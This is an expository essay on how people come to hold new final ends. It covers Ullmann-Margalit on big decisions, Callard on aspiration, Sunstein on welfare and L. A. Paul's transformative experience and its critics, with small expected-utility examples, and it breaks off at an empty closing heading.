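# How People Acquire New Final Ends: Aspiration and Transformative Experience

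## What it is to gain a new final end, and why it is puzzling

People sometimes come to care, for its own sake, about something that once meant nothing to them, such as a child, an art, a faith or a vocation. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can bring about such a change for good reasons, and decision theorists disagree about how to represent it. For example, a woman buys a house with a garden and takes no interest in it, mowing the lawn only when the neighbours complain. In the second summer she plants beans to save money. Ten years later she gardens most days, spends far more on it than the beans ever saved, and turns down weekends away in May because the garden needs the most work then. Gardening has become a *final end* of hers, meaning something a person values or pursues for its own sake.

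### Final and instrumental ends

The bean patch began as an *instrumental end*, which she pursued because it helped bring about something else, a smaller grocery bill. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, uses a two-mile run to distinguish instrumental ends from final ones. The run is a final end for someone who runs just to be out running, and an instrumental end for someone who runs to be healthy. Schmidtz also describes constitutive ends. When someone runs to get aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive end because it is the exercise, not a cause of it. One activity can be several kinds of end at once, so the gardener may value the work both for its own sake and for the beans.

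Something pursued as a means can remain only a means for a lifetime, or it can become a final end. Schmidtz imagines Kate, who becomes a surgeon for the prestige; if she stops wanting prestige, she loses her reason for being a surgeon. A young academic, by contrast, may notice that good things happen to people who love to write, cultivate that love for the sake of a job, and still want to write after retirement. Schmidtz denies that whatever led a person to choose an end must remain the reason for pursuing it. He argues that no definition guarantees this, and that whether people keep their original reasons is an empirical matter.

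It is hard to tell whether someone values a thing as a means or as an end. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, offers a test: a person who values something only as a means would give it up without a sense of loss if the same goods came from elsewhere. By this test, if the gardener would mind losing her garden even when offered free vegetables and equally good exercise, she does not value it only as a means. The test is useful, but feelings are an uncertain sign. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, points out that people get angry when a car breaks down even if the family has another one, and that they can want a pleasure for its own sake without grieving when it stops. Nor does being irreplaceable show that a thing is valued as an end. In one of Tenen's examples, Candace loses a ring that her partner inherited from a grandmother. No other ring can replace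 it, yet Candace cared about it only for her partner's sake. Tenen looks instead at where a person's reasons come from. On this view, to value a thing for the sake of something else is to take up certain reasons because one wants the thing to contribute to that other end. The question about the gardener is then whether her reasons to dig and prune depend on her wanting gardening to contribute to something else.

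None of this implies that a final end is good. Someone who comes to love feuding with the neighbours for its own sake has also gained a final end. Schmidtz defines ends as things people do pursue, whether or not they ought to, and Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the distinction between ends and means with that between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness.

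### What valuing involves

The gardener of ten years ago might have agreed that gardening is a fine thing to do. What she lacked was everything else that goes into valuing it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in a 2010 essay called "Valuing", analysed the attitude into four components, which Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, paraphrases as follows:

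- a belief that the object is good
- an emotional sensitivity in relation to it
- a disposition to see it as giving one reasons to act
- a tendency to experience all of this as warranted

Scheffler limited the last component to the emotions. Callard extends it to the belief and the motivation, which suits the study of new ends because a person halfway through such a change may doubt any of the three.

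Opera is the standard illustration. Callard's mother loves opera, which would explain an expensive trip to Bayreuth to hear it. Callard believes that opera is valuable but does not much care about it, so her friends would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany for a performance. Kubala adds that someone who values opera feels ecstasy at the finale of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment at a cancelled performance, senses that these feelings are fitting, and habitually gives opera some priority when making plans. People can believe any number of things valuable, but their time and emotions limit how many they can value. Gaining a final end is therefore a much larger change than coming to believe that something is valuable.

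Kubala doubts that the opinion is necessary, and his counterexample is someone who acquires a new interest. Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of everyone's time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He is not ashamed of this, but he still says that following football is not worthwhile. A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael values the buzz of the tournament, which he does think worthwhile, and Kubala accepts that the best check is whether Rafael keeps watching after the tournament ends. If he does, the case suggests that the components of valuing can arrive at different times, with the belief last. It would then be hard to say when the gardener's new end began.

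### Utility and the fixed-goal model

Economists and decision theorists describe people more sparingly, by their preferences. To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher, and a *utility function* is a list of numbers that says how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. Often the agent cannot be sure which outcome an act will bring. The agent then multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the act, and adds up the results. The total is the act's *expected utility*:

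EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The theory recommends whichever act has the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a long walk and a 0.6 probability of rain. Suppose a walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but minds getting wet less, and assigns them 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker should leave it at home. Both use the same forecast and calculate correctly, and as long as each walker's preferences are consistent, the theory provides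 no way to judge whose utilities are better to have.

In this framework, a person prefers outcomes non-instrumentally and prefers acts as ways of getting them, so final ends enter through the utilities of outcomes. The *fixed-goal model* adds the assumption that the agent's final goals never change and that its other aims all serve them. The forecast may change, and the decision about the umbrella with it, but the utilities of 10, 5 and 0 stay the same for life. Expected utility theory does not require this, since it needs only the utilities that the agent has at the moment of choice, but theorists have usually treated them as fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, describe a discipline that assumed static preferences for most of its history. Schmidtz finds a related outlook across the social sciences, an "instrumental model" on which reason selects means and takes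 ends as given, and cites Bertrand Russell's 1954 remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". However, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that humans, like other evolved agents, have many values that different circumstances trigger, and no single utility function.

A utility function also omits much of what Scheffler's account includes. It represents how strongly the gardener prefers an afternoon with the roses, but not whether she approves of that preference or what she finds valuable about roses.

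### Four changes that look alike

The fixed-goal model has lasted because it can explain much apparent change. A neighbor's observations of the gardener over those ten years would fit several different histories.

Someone who takes up gardening may have learned a better means to an end she already had. For example, she may have always wanted to keep fit, read that digging would do her more good than the gym, and switched. Or she may have learned a fact about what she already wanted. She may have always loved slow, quiet work with her hands and discovered, by trying it, that gardening offered this. Gardening is then an instance of what she wanted rather than a means to it, as Schmidtz's run is an instance of exercise. In both cases she keeps the final ends she started with. Only her beliefs change, not her utilities, so a fixed-goal model can explain why she gardens.

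Other people may have instilled the value in the gardener. Suppose a mother-in-law moved in, praised every seedling and marched her outside each weekend until she came to like gardening. Callard calls the educational version of this the parental model, in which the teachers know what is valuable about the lessons and the children go along out of trust, compulsion, enjoyment or the hope of a reward. Callard borrows a criterion from the philosopher Joseph Raz to separate what people do to themselves from what happens to them. A change is a person's own work when she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons for being in the changed condition. Someone who loses her accent over years abroad cannot explain the change in that way, and neither can this gardener. She has a new final end and her utilities have changed, but a modeller can treat the change as something that happened to her,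 like an illness or a change in the weather. Her list of utilities is different afterwards, but she made no choice that the theory has to explain.

New final ends are hardest to explain when people acquire them partly through their own efforts. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He does not expect music to relieve his stress at work or make him look sophisticated, and the classes and tickets take time and money from projects he already has. He could say that he is after the intrinsic value of music, but this would sound unconvincing because he does not appreciate that value yet. Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration* and distinguishes it from *self-cultivation*, in which people change themselves to serve values they already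 have.

In real life, these histories mix. The gardener may have started for the money, found that she liked the quiet, and kept going at first because a neighbour brought cuttings round. The question for the theory is whether better means, discovered facts and outside influences together leave anything unexplained.

### By what does one judge the acquisition of an end?

If something does remain, a theory that judges choices by the chooser's present ends faces a dilemma. If the gardener's existing ends give her reason to come to value gardening, then gardening seems to be one more way of serving them, and we can hardly see what is new about it. If they do not, she has no reason to pursue it, and the change seems to be something that happened to her. Callard thinks many philosophers are committed to these two options, even where they do not spell them out. *Goals and the Structure of Experience*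 (2025), a paper on goal-directed behaviour, raises the same circularity by asking how an agent can use its value function to select goals if its goals determine that function.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Schmidtz's academic had a career reason for learning to love writing, but that love, once acquired, did not depend on the career. An existing end can thus give someone a reason to acquire a new one. But this helps only when acquiring the new end would serve an existing one, and Bill's music lessons detract from his existing projects.

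Judging by the later ends is no easier. Suppose the two walkers with different numbers are one person ten years apart, and a decision this person makes today will turn the first into the second. The person should take the umbrella according to the earlier list but leave it at home according to the later one, and the arithmetic is right both times. The gardener is glad that she gardens, but she would probably be glad of bell-ringing if she had taken that up instead, so her gladness is weak evidence that she chose well.

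If people judge their choices by the ends they have now, it is unclear how they can judge whether to acquire a new one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, writing on big decisions in 2006, thought that rational choice does not extend to such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul's 2014 book on transformative experience renewed attention to the topic. Callard has since argued that a person can rationally work towards a value she does not yet fully grasp.

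Very different kinds of evidence bear on the question. Arguments can establish whether the idea of acquiring an end for good reasons is coherent, but not whether anyone actually does so. Formal models make the assumptions exact, but a model with fixed goals and one with changing goals can predict the same behaviour, so a good fit does not show which is right. Case histories preserve the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time, but Callard concedes that examples are "prone to collapse under theoretical pressure", because a sceptic can always redescribe the first faint liking for music as the effect of a value the person already had. By following the same people for years, researchers can date a change and check whether it outlasts the excitement, as Rafael's case requires, but they cannot tell from a changed questionnaire score whether the person worked for it. Surveys record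 how people think about life-changing choices, which may not be how they make them. Experiments are the best way to find out what causes a shift in what people value, but few can run for the ten years that the gardener's change took.

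## Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions: opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit studied trivial decisions before turning to big ones. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), she and Sidney Morgenbesser considered a shopper who wants a can of Campbell's soup and has no reason to prefer any one can in a row of identical ones. If choosing means deciding for a reason, the shopper cannot choose, yet shoppers still take a can. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser called this *picking*.

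People also pick when a lot is at stake. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, recounts two more cases from the 1977 paper. Someone who faces two identical doors, with a treasure behind one of them, has no reason to open the left one rather than the right. Someone booking a hotel could compare all the hotels and find reasons to prefer one, but may sensibly save the time and take any of them. Picking is rational in these cases. The person's preferences stay the same and do not single out an option.

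Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also suggested that picking may be fundamental to what people are. Ben-Menahem quotes an argument by Ullmann-Margalit that would explain why. Reasons always come from within some framework of values and norms, so nobody can use them to justify the framework itself. For example, a person cannot decide to be moral for moral reasons without already accepting morality. People must therefore adopt their most basic standards "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

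The soup shelf is an imperfect model for this because the shopper already wants soup and ranks the cans equally, whereas someone with no basic standards has no ranking at all. Ben-Menahem objects instead that the argument treats a person's convictions as a deductive system resting on a few unprovable axioms. She argues that real convictions have no such structure and that people do question their deepest ones when they see where those convictions lead, as disillusioned communists and kibbutz members have done. This explains well how someone can lose a final end for good reasons. It is less helpful in explaining how someone gains one, because disappointment with communism does not give anyone a reason to love something else.

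### What makes a decision big

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) begins by comparing decision theory to Newton's laws, which hold for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. She suggests that decision theory likewise fits only middle-sized decisions. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives planning the week's groceries as an example of a middle-sized decision, since the shopper has stable tastes and a fair idea of prices. Reaching for one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision. Taking on all the preferences, beliefs and habits of a friend from another culture would be a big one.

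Ullmann-Margalit had worked out most of this two decades earlier. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an essay in the 1984/85 yearbook of a Berlin research institute, covers only decisions about one's own life, so a judge's death sentence does not count, however grave it is. She calls a big personal decision *opting* if it has four features:

- It abruptly transforms the person's core, meaning her beliefs and utilities.
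- She cannot reverse it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows that she has a genuine choice between viable alternatives, and that the choice will change her core irrevocably.
- The option she rejects keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, and she may judge how her life has gone by comparison with it.

Accidents, bereavements and military drafts can change people just as much, but those people did not choose the change. Ullmann-Margalit's examples of opting include King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and the Zionist pioneers who left everything behind in the 1920s to become the "New Jews" of their ideals. Another is a gifted young person who must choose between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a mathematician. She offers all these examples tentatively, because an observer can easily mistake other kinds of change for opting.

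One of these is *converting*. A convert also makes a life-changing move and knows it, but feels compelled and does not think she has a choice. Afterwards she regards her old life as wrong or even wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was a convert when he went to live as a peasant, and that the Apostles were converts when they left their families to follow Jesus. Changing one's official religion does not always count as converting in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and Ullmann-Margalit classes such cases as ordinary decisions or occasionally as opting.

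A person who is *drifting* knows she is making decisions but does not realise that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming locked into a marriage or career through a series of small commitments. They also reported a study suggesting that many lawbreakers come to a life of crime this way. In Ullmann-Margalit's examples from fiction, the heroine of Theodor Fontane's *Effi Briest* drifts into a brief affair that proves catastrophic, while Anna Karenina opts for her affair.

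| | Does the person think she has a genuine choice? | Does she think her core will change irrevocably? |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

The categories depend on what the person believed at the time, so the same emigration or religious vow could belong in any of them. Only opting raises a problem for decision theory. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that causes and motives typically drive conversions, and a drifter never faces the big question. An opter faces it, and other people expect her to have reasons for her answer.

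### The old person and the new person

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people are more slapdash about big decisions than about ordinary ones, even though more is at stake, but she did not know how conclusive it was. Some people she asked felt that calculation belittles a big decision, and that people should follow their instincts after some initial fact-finding. A note in *Big Decisions* describes how the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth tried to decide about a post at another university by listing the pluses and minuses. Halfway through, she exclaimed that it was "not coming out right" and that she needed more pluses on the other side.

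Ellsworth seems to have known what she wanted, but Ullmann-Margalit is concerned that an opter's wants will change. She imagines someone who is fully informed, has consistent beliefs and desires, and takes the option that best satisfies those desires. On the usual account, this is what it means to choose rationally. But this makes rationality relative to the chooser's beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls the chooser's *rationality base*, and opting replaces one rationality base with another.

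Not every change in beliefs and desires has this effect. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three levels at which a person's rationality can change. The most general level consists of principles, such as the rule to maximise expected utility, and an opter can keep these. The most specific level consists of particular probabilities and utilities. Suppose the chance of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for the walker with the stronger dislike of getting wet. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home then rises from 4 to 7, above the 5 for taking it, so the walker should now leave it. This change is harmless because the walker can calculate what follows from it.

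Opting works at a level in between, where a person organises her experience and comes to assign probabilities and utilities in the first place. Ullmann-Margalit compares the change to a gestalt switch, as when the figure and background of a picture swap. It is as if the walker stopped sorting walks into wet and dry ones. The new probabilities and utilities could not be calculated from the old ones.

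This argument combines two difficulties. The first is that the opter cannot tell what her new rationality base will be. L. A. Paul later made a related kind of ignorance central to her account of transformative experience. The second is that the opter's old and new bases may support opposite verdicts, even when she can predict both.

A story in a note to *Big Decisions* shows the conflict almost by itself. A man hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences, while New Person had them and approved of having them. In terms of utilities:

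U_old(no child) > U_old(child), but U_new(child) > U_new(no child)

We can apply the rule to maximise expected utility only once someone has chosen which utility function to use. The father's happiness doesn't settle whether he chose well, just as the gardener's gladness didn't settle whether she had. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is to answer the question, "and on whose behalf?"

She does not conclude that opters are irrational. People can be irrational about something only if there is a rational way to go about it, and here there may be none. She adds that "rational" can mean optimal, reasonable or merely not mad, and her argument shows only that opting cannot be rational in the sense of optimal. In a passage from 2006 that Ben-Menahem quotes, she calls opting "a gamble on one's future self as a transformed assessor". Standard theory does not recognise this kind of difficulty because, as Ullmann-Margalit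 (2007) points out in *Difficult Choices*, a choice that aims to maximise some value can be hard to calculate but never difficult in principle.

How widely the argument applies depends on how much of the old base survives. Ullmann-Margalit defines opting as involving a sharp break, but her examples do not establish that the people in them underwent one. The new father probably still minded pain and enjoyed his friends' company. Someone in his position can compare the two lives by what both of his selves care about, and sometimes one life will be better by that standard. This does not resolve his own case, because Old Person and New Person disagree about whether it is bad to be boring in that way. But it does suggest that many life-changing decisions are less of a gamble than his.

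### Small, reversible steps

Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether people can opt reasonably, but she recommends that they avoid having to opt by breaking a big step into smaller, reversible ones. A woman unsure about marrying a man can live with him for a while. An academic offered a chair in a country she has never visited can teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family before deciding. By then the decision may no longer feel like opting.

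Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wrote about this strategy with Ullmann-Margalit in 1999, argues in *Second-Order Decisions* (2023) that small steps suit people who lack reliable information and reasonably fear consequences they cannot foresee. The academic fits this description. A term abroad lets her sample the new life and still go home.

Small steps reduce ignorance and let a person turn back, but they do not remove the conflict between two rationality bases. Suppose that the academic at first assigns a utility of 10 to a future at home and 4 to a future abroad. A term of teaching abroad requires little sacrifice, so she goes. By the end of the term the utilities are 8 and 6, close enough to make a year's trial worthwhile. After the year they are 6 and 9, and she accepts the chair. Each decision was reasonable by the utilities she had when she made it, but by her original utilities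 she has given up a future worth 10 for one worth 4.

Whether the whole change was rational depends on why the numbers moved. The original 4 may have been a poor guess about how much the new country would offer of things she already cared about, such as good colleagues and time for research. If so, the trial corrected a mistake, and the move is rational on her old base once that base is properly informed. But the 4 may have been accurate, and the year abroad may have given her new ends. In that case, taking the change in steps spread it over time but did not justify it. The academic herself may be unable to tell which happened.

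By Ullmann-Margalit's definition, the academic is not drifting as long as she knows where her steps may lead. But deliberate small steps can easily turn into drift. Sunstein warns that steps that are each rational can add up to harm, as with one more cigarette or another weekend's gambling. Reversing also gets harder over time. After a year, the academic's children have friends at their new school, and the trial has become ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love similarly: no single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after decades together people find that the relationship has changed them radically. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that some drifters deceive themselves by ignoring signs that they face a big decision. She speculated that people may also avoid opting by letting one alternative come to seem inevitable, so that the choice feels like a conversion.

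Some decisions do not allow small steps. A couple can look after a nephew for a weekend, but they cannot have a child on a trial basis. Even when a person can proceed sensibly by small steps, they still lack a standard for judging the whole change. Agnes Callard replies to Ullmann-Margalit that the change is one long effort of learning to value something, which a series of separate decisions does not capture.

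### Pascal's gambler and Parfit's Russian

Blaise Pascal recommended gradual steps in the seventeenth century because they change the person who takes them. His wager, in the *Pensées*, is an argument for believing in God. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, the believer loses little. Any positive probability that God exists therefore gives belief infinite expected utility. Pascal imagines a listener who accepts the argument but still cannot believe. He advises this man to copy others who were once in his position, by taking holy water, having masses said and acting as if he believed. Pascal says that the man will come to believe in time.

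Ullmann-Margalit sees Pascal's wager as an attempt to bring unbelievers to the Catholic faith by reasoned decision, without a conversion experience. The wager avoids her problem because the gambler wants happiness from the start, so his old rationality base supports the change. In Callard's terms, he is practising self-cultivation, not aspiration. He may still come to love God for God's sake and feel ashamed that he began with a bet.

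The gambler's practice also has a different purpose from the academic's trial. She goes abroad to find out whether the new life suits her, so she needs to remain a fair judge of it, while he attends mass to become someone who no longer doubts. The better his method works, the less he can learn from his later conviction about whether he was right to start. Actual trials can serve both purposes, because people who live together to test a relationship also grow attached by doing so.

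Derek Parfit, by contrast, imagines a man who tries to prevent a change in himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him and asks her to think of him as someone else if he loses them. Parfit uses the case to ask whether the older man could release her from the promise she made to his younger self.

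Parfit discusses such cases as part of a theory of personal identity. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit says she prefers to speak of "personality identity". Her argument requires only that the opter's character change a great deal, not that the opter literally become someone else.

Like the man who feared becoming a boring father, the Russian would rather not have the preferences he expects to acquire, but many readers will side with the Russian's younger self and the father's older one. The pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The peasants' need for land may explain it, or the thought that a rich man who drops his ideals becomes worse, while a man who grows absorbed in his child does not. Both explanations rely on a standard independent of the man's preferences before or after the change.

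### Sunstein's appeal to welfare

Sunstein proposes such a standard in *Deciding to Opt* (2023). He agrees with Ullmann-Margalit that opting seriously challenges decision theory, because the chooser's preferences and values do not stay constant. He therefore asks which option would make a person's life better, rather than which would satisfy her preferences. He thinks the answer depends on pleasure, purpose, and what psychologists call psychological richness, meaning a variety of experiences and perspectives, including some that alter a person's values.

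Sunstein applied this to parenthood in *Episode 266* of the investing podcast Rational Reminder. One person might have a child because she expects a more meaningful life. Another might decline because she expects to struggle for money and lose touch with her friends and work. Sunstein considers both completely rational and rejects the view that such decisions are impossible to work out. He adds that people should count the well-being of others affected by the decision, who in the Russian's case would include the peasants.

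Old Person and New Person can both ask about welfare, though they may answer differently. The father might have judged a life by its variety before he had the child, and by its closeness to one other person afterwards. Sunstein concedes that it may be hard to say what welfare is, but insists that welfare is the right thing to ask about. If some lives are better for people than others, whatever they happen to think, then at least one of the father's two selves can be mistaken, and he has something to reason about. If welfare depends on what a person cares about, the problem of the two bases returns. Sunstein's wording on the podcast allows for this second view, because he advises asking what makes your life better but also says "given what you care about today".

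His proposal also brings back something close to a fixed-goal model. An agent whose permanent final goal is a good life could have a child, join a monastery or emigrate whenever this promised more welfare, without ever changing that goal. The model could explain why a man decides to become a parent, but not how he comes to care about his daughter for her own sake, since no forecast of his own welfare could have made him do that.

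## Paul's argument that transformative experiences defeat ordinary choice

The man who feared becoming a boring father knew how parenthood would change him. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, thinks that people facing life-changing decisions usually know far less than he did. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences are so new that people cannot know what they are like until they have them, and that many of these also change what people care about.

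In Paul's best-known example, from the talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), someone has a single chance to become a vampire. That person would gain immortality, speed and strength, and would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell her it is fabulous, but when she asks for details, they say no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks the decision to have a first child has the same structure. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul adds going to college, joining the military and emigrating.

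An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it is of a kind new to the person and teaches her what that kind of experience is like, which she could not have learned any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or how she defines herself. Paul reserves the term *transformative experience* for those that do both. As Randell (2023) explains in *Familiar transformative experiences*, Paul requires a new kind of experience, so eating another apple does not qualify for someone already familiar with apples, even though each one tastes slightly different.

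### The argument step by step

According to Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, people ordinarily decide whether to have a child by picturing life with one and life without, and asking which they would rather live. Her argument that nobody can do this rationally runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who chooses in this way has to estimate how good each life would be for her to live. Paul calls this its *subjective value*.
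2. She estimates it by imagining the life from the inside.
3. She can imagine an experience accurately only if she has had one of that kind.
4. She has never had an experience of the kind that becoming a vampire, or a parent, would bring.
5. She therefore has no rational basis for assigning a subjective value to that life, and cannot work out the expected utility of choosing it.
6. The experience may also replace the core preferences by which she would judge it.
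7. She cannot foresee which preferences she will have afterwards, because they depend on what the experience is like.
8. So even if she could value the new life by her present preferences, she would not know whether her later self would agree, or which self's preferences should count.

Steps 1 to 5 are the epistemic part of the argument, and steps 6 to 8 are the personal part.

Paul supports step 3 with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul argues that a prospective parent is in the same position, because nothing else resembles the exhaustion, the hormonal changes and the attachment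 that follow a birth. Babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but not what it is like to have their own. In her 2014 talk, Paul also argues that parents become attached to a particular child, and nobody knows in advance what that child will be like.

Step 5 describes a deeper ignorance than not knowing whether it will rain. Even if the walker had no idea how likely rain was, she could still follow a rule. She could take the umbrella to avoid the worst outcome, since the least she can get is 5 with it and 0 without it. Or she could leave it at home for a chance at the best outcome, 10. Both rules require utilities, and Paul argues that a prospective parent does not have them and could guess one correctly only by luck.

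The argument applies equally to people who decide against having children because they think they would dislike it. It does not apply to someone who decides for reasons other than what parenthood would be like, as people once did when they needed an heir or farm workers. But Paul thinks such reasons rarely settle the decision today, because the experience of parenthood could be good or bad enough to outweigh them, and a prospective parent cannot tell whether it will be.

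The personal side of a transformative experience would raise a problem even for someone who could foresee her new preferences, as the man who feared becoming boring did. In the 2014 talk, Paul describes a person who regards being child-free as part of who she is, but learns from all the research that, once she had a child, she would value parenthood far more than her present life. If she ought to maximise utility, it seems she should replace her present self with one that has different preferences. Paul thinks rationality would then require a kind of self-alienation.

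Paul also distrusts the later self's approval. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) points out that people seem happy after a frontal lobotomy, which is no reason to have one. Likewise, the vampires' enthusiasm proves that they like being vampires, but not that a human, who has no wish to drink blood, should want to become one.

### Either part without the other

Eating durian for the first time is epistemically but not personally transformative. Durian is a Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. In a talk she gave before ever tasting it, Paul imagined choosing between durian and pineapple for breakfast in Thailand. She argued that she could not choose by taste because she could not assign a value to tasting durian. But she could have flipped a coin, and the breakfast would not have changed what she cared about in life.

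Parfit's young Russian has the opposite problem. He comes from an aristocratic family, so he presumably knows how landowners live, but that knowledge does not settle whether his present ideals should bind a later self who has lost them.

In Paul's central cases, the two kinds of transformation are connected, because what people learn from the experience changes what they value. Randell argues that even experiences people could largely imagine can transform them. Andrew, for example, is an emergency doctor who has often imagined what his patients go through. When an accident makes him a patient, nothing about his stay is unexpected, but it still transforms him.

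The two problems therefore need different remedies. Paul could have ended her ignorance by eating one slice of durian, but the Russian could run an estate for a year and still not know which of his selves to obey.

### Can people learn enough in advance?

Many critics deny that prospective parents are as ignorant as Mary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that people learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy likewise argues that people can know what having a child is like from similar experiences. Paul replies that if Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough to parenthood, they had already transformed her, and becoming a parent would not transform her again. This reply preserves the claim that nobody can know what a transformative experience is like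 in advance, but makes the claim nearly true by definition. It also leaves open how many prospective parents are in Harman's position.

Nathaniel Sharadin starts from effects of parenthood other than how it feels, such as the sleep and money that new parents typically lose. Many people already know what those losses feel like, so they can form some idea of parenthood from its familiar parts. However, those parts are mostly drawbacks. If Paul is right that nobody can anticipate their attachment to their own child, someone who considers only the familiar parts will think parenthood is worse than it is.

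Amy Kind argues that imagination is a skill which people have to different degrees. A good imaginer could start from the experience of babysitting and gradually scale it up to imagine parenthood, perhaps with help from novels and films. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations for much of the difficulty of foreseeing new experiences. Often a detail hasn't occurred to us: few people have considered that coffee drunk by a giraffe would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. People also trust their imaginations too much, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of depression. On both views, people fail to foresee an experience because they imagine it badly, not because foreseeing it is impossible in principle.

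Paul accepts that people can train their imaginations, but doubts that this can get them very far. Her example is someone who tells a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would be right to object, but a prospective parent may not need to know as much as the veteran does. Randell reports an argument by Yuri Cath that memory, too, gives people only an imperfect model of a future experience. Paul allows that a mother of one knows what having a child is like, even though the mother cannot foresee exactly what a second child will be like. If an imperfect model is good enough for her, it is unclear why one built by imagination could never be good enough for anyone else.

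Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative choices are uniquely hard to forecast, though people might predict both kinds of feelings poorly.

### The mystery box

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, agree with Paul that nobody can fully know what a new kind of experience is like before having it, but they deny that people need this knowledge to estimate how good the experience would be. They imagine a free funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Thousands of customers have gone inside and had an experience that was almost certainly new to them, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside,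 but she has excellent reason to go in.

She could also use evidence other than testimony. Anyone who watches a dog racing around a beach can see that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Similar experiences also help, as when a childless kindergarten teacher who loves the work considers having a child. In some cases people need only a rough idea of which option is better. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon discusses people considering gender transition, many of whom are severely depressed. Someone in that position may know that staying as they are would be terrible, and can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like.

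Paul accepted the closet example in correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, but replied that people often disagree widely about how good a transformative experience is. They answered that disagreement is an ordinary problem of evidence. Suppose that half of those who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. If Mary assigns a utility of 4 to a taste she quite likes, −2 to slight nausea and 0 to skipping the fruit, then:

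EU(durian) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1

She should try it, although she doesn't know what it tastes like.

Paul would question the 4 and the −2. She argues that someone who has never tasted Vegemite learns little from the words "delicious" and "disgusting", because she also needs to know how intense the experience would be. With food, other people can often help by comparing it to something familiar, as when they tell Mary that they would choose durian over pineapple, which she already knows. Parents can make comparisons too, but a father who says that his daughter matters more to him than his career ever did may be judging by preferences that he acquired when he became a father.

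The closet example is convincing because customers presumably come out with the same preferences they had when they went in. If the closet made everyone who entered it love closets, their unanimous praise would be no more useful to Mary than the vampires' praise is to a human. Testimony can therefore answer much of the epistemic part of Paul's argument, but not the personal part. Dougherty and colleagues agree that changing preferences are a real difficulty for decision theory, but add that the difficulty is familiar and would arise whether or not the experience was new.

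### Statistics and reference classes

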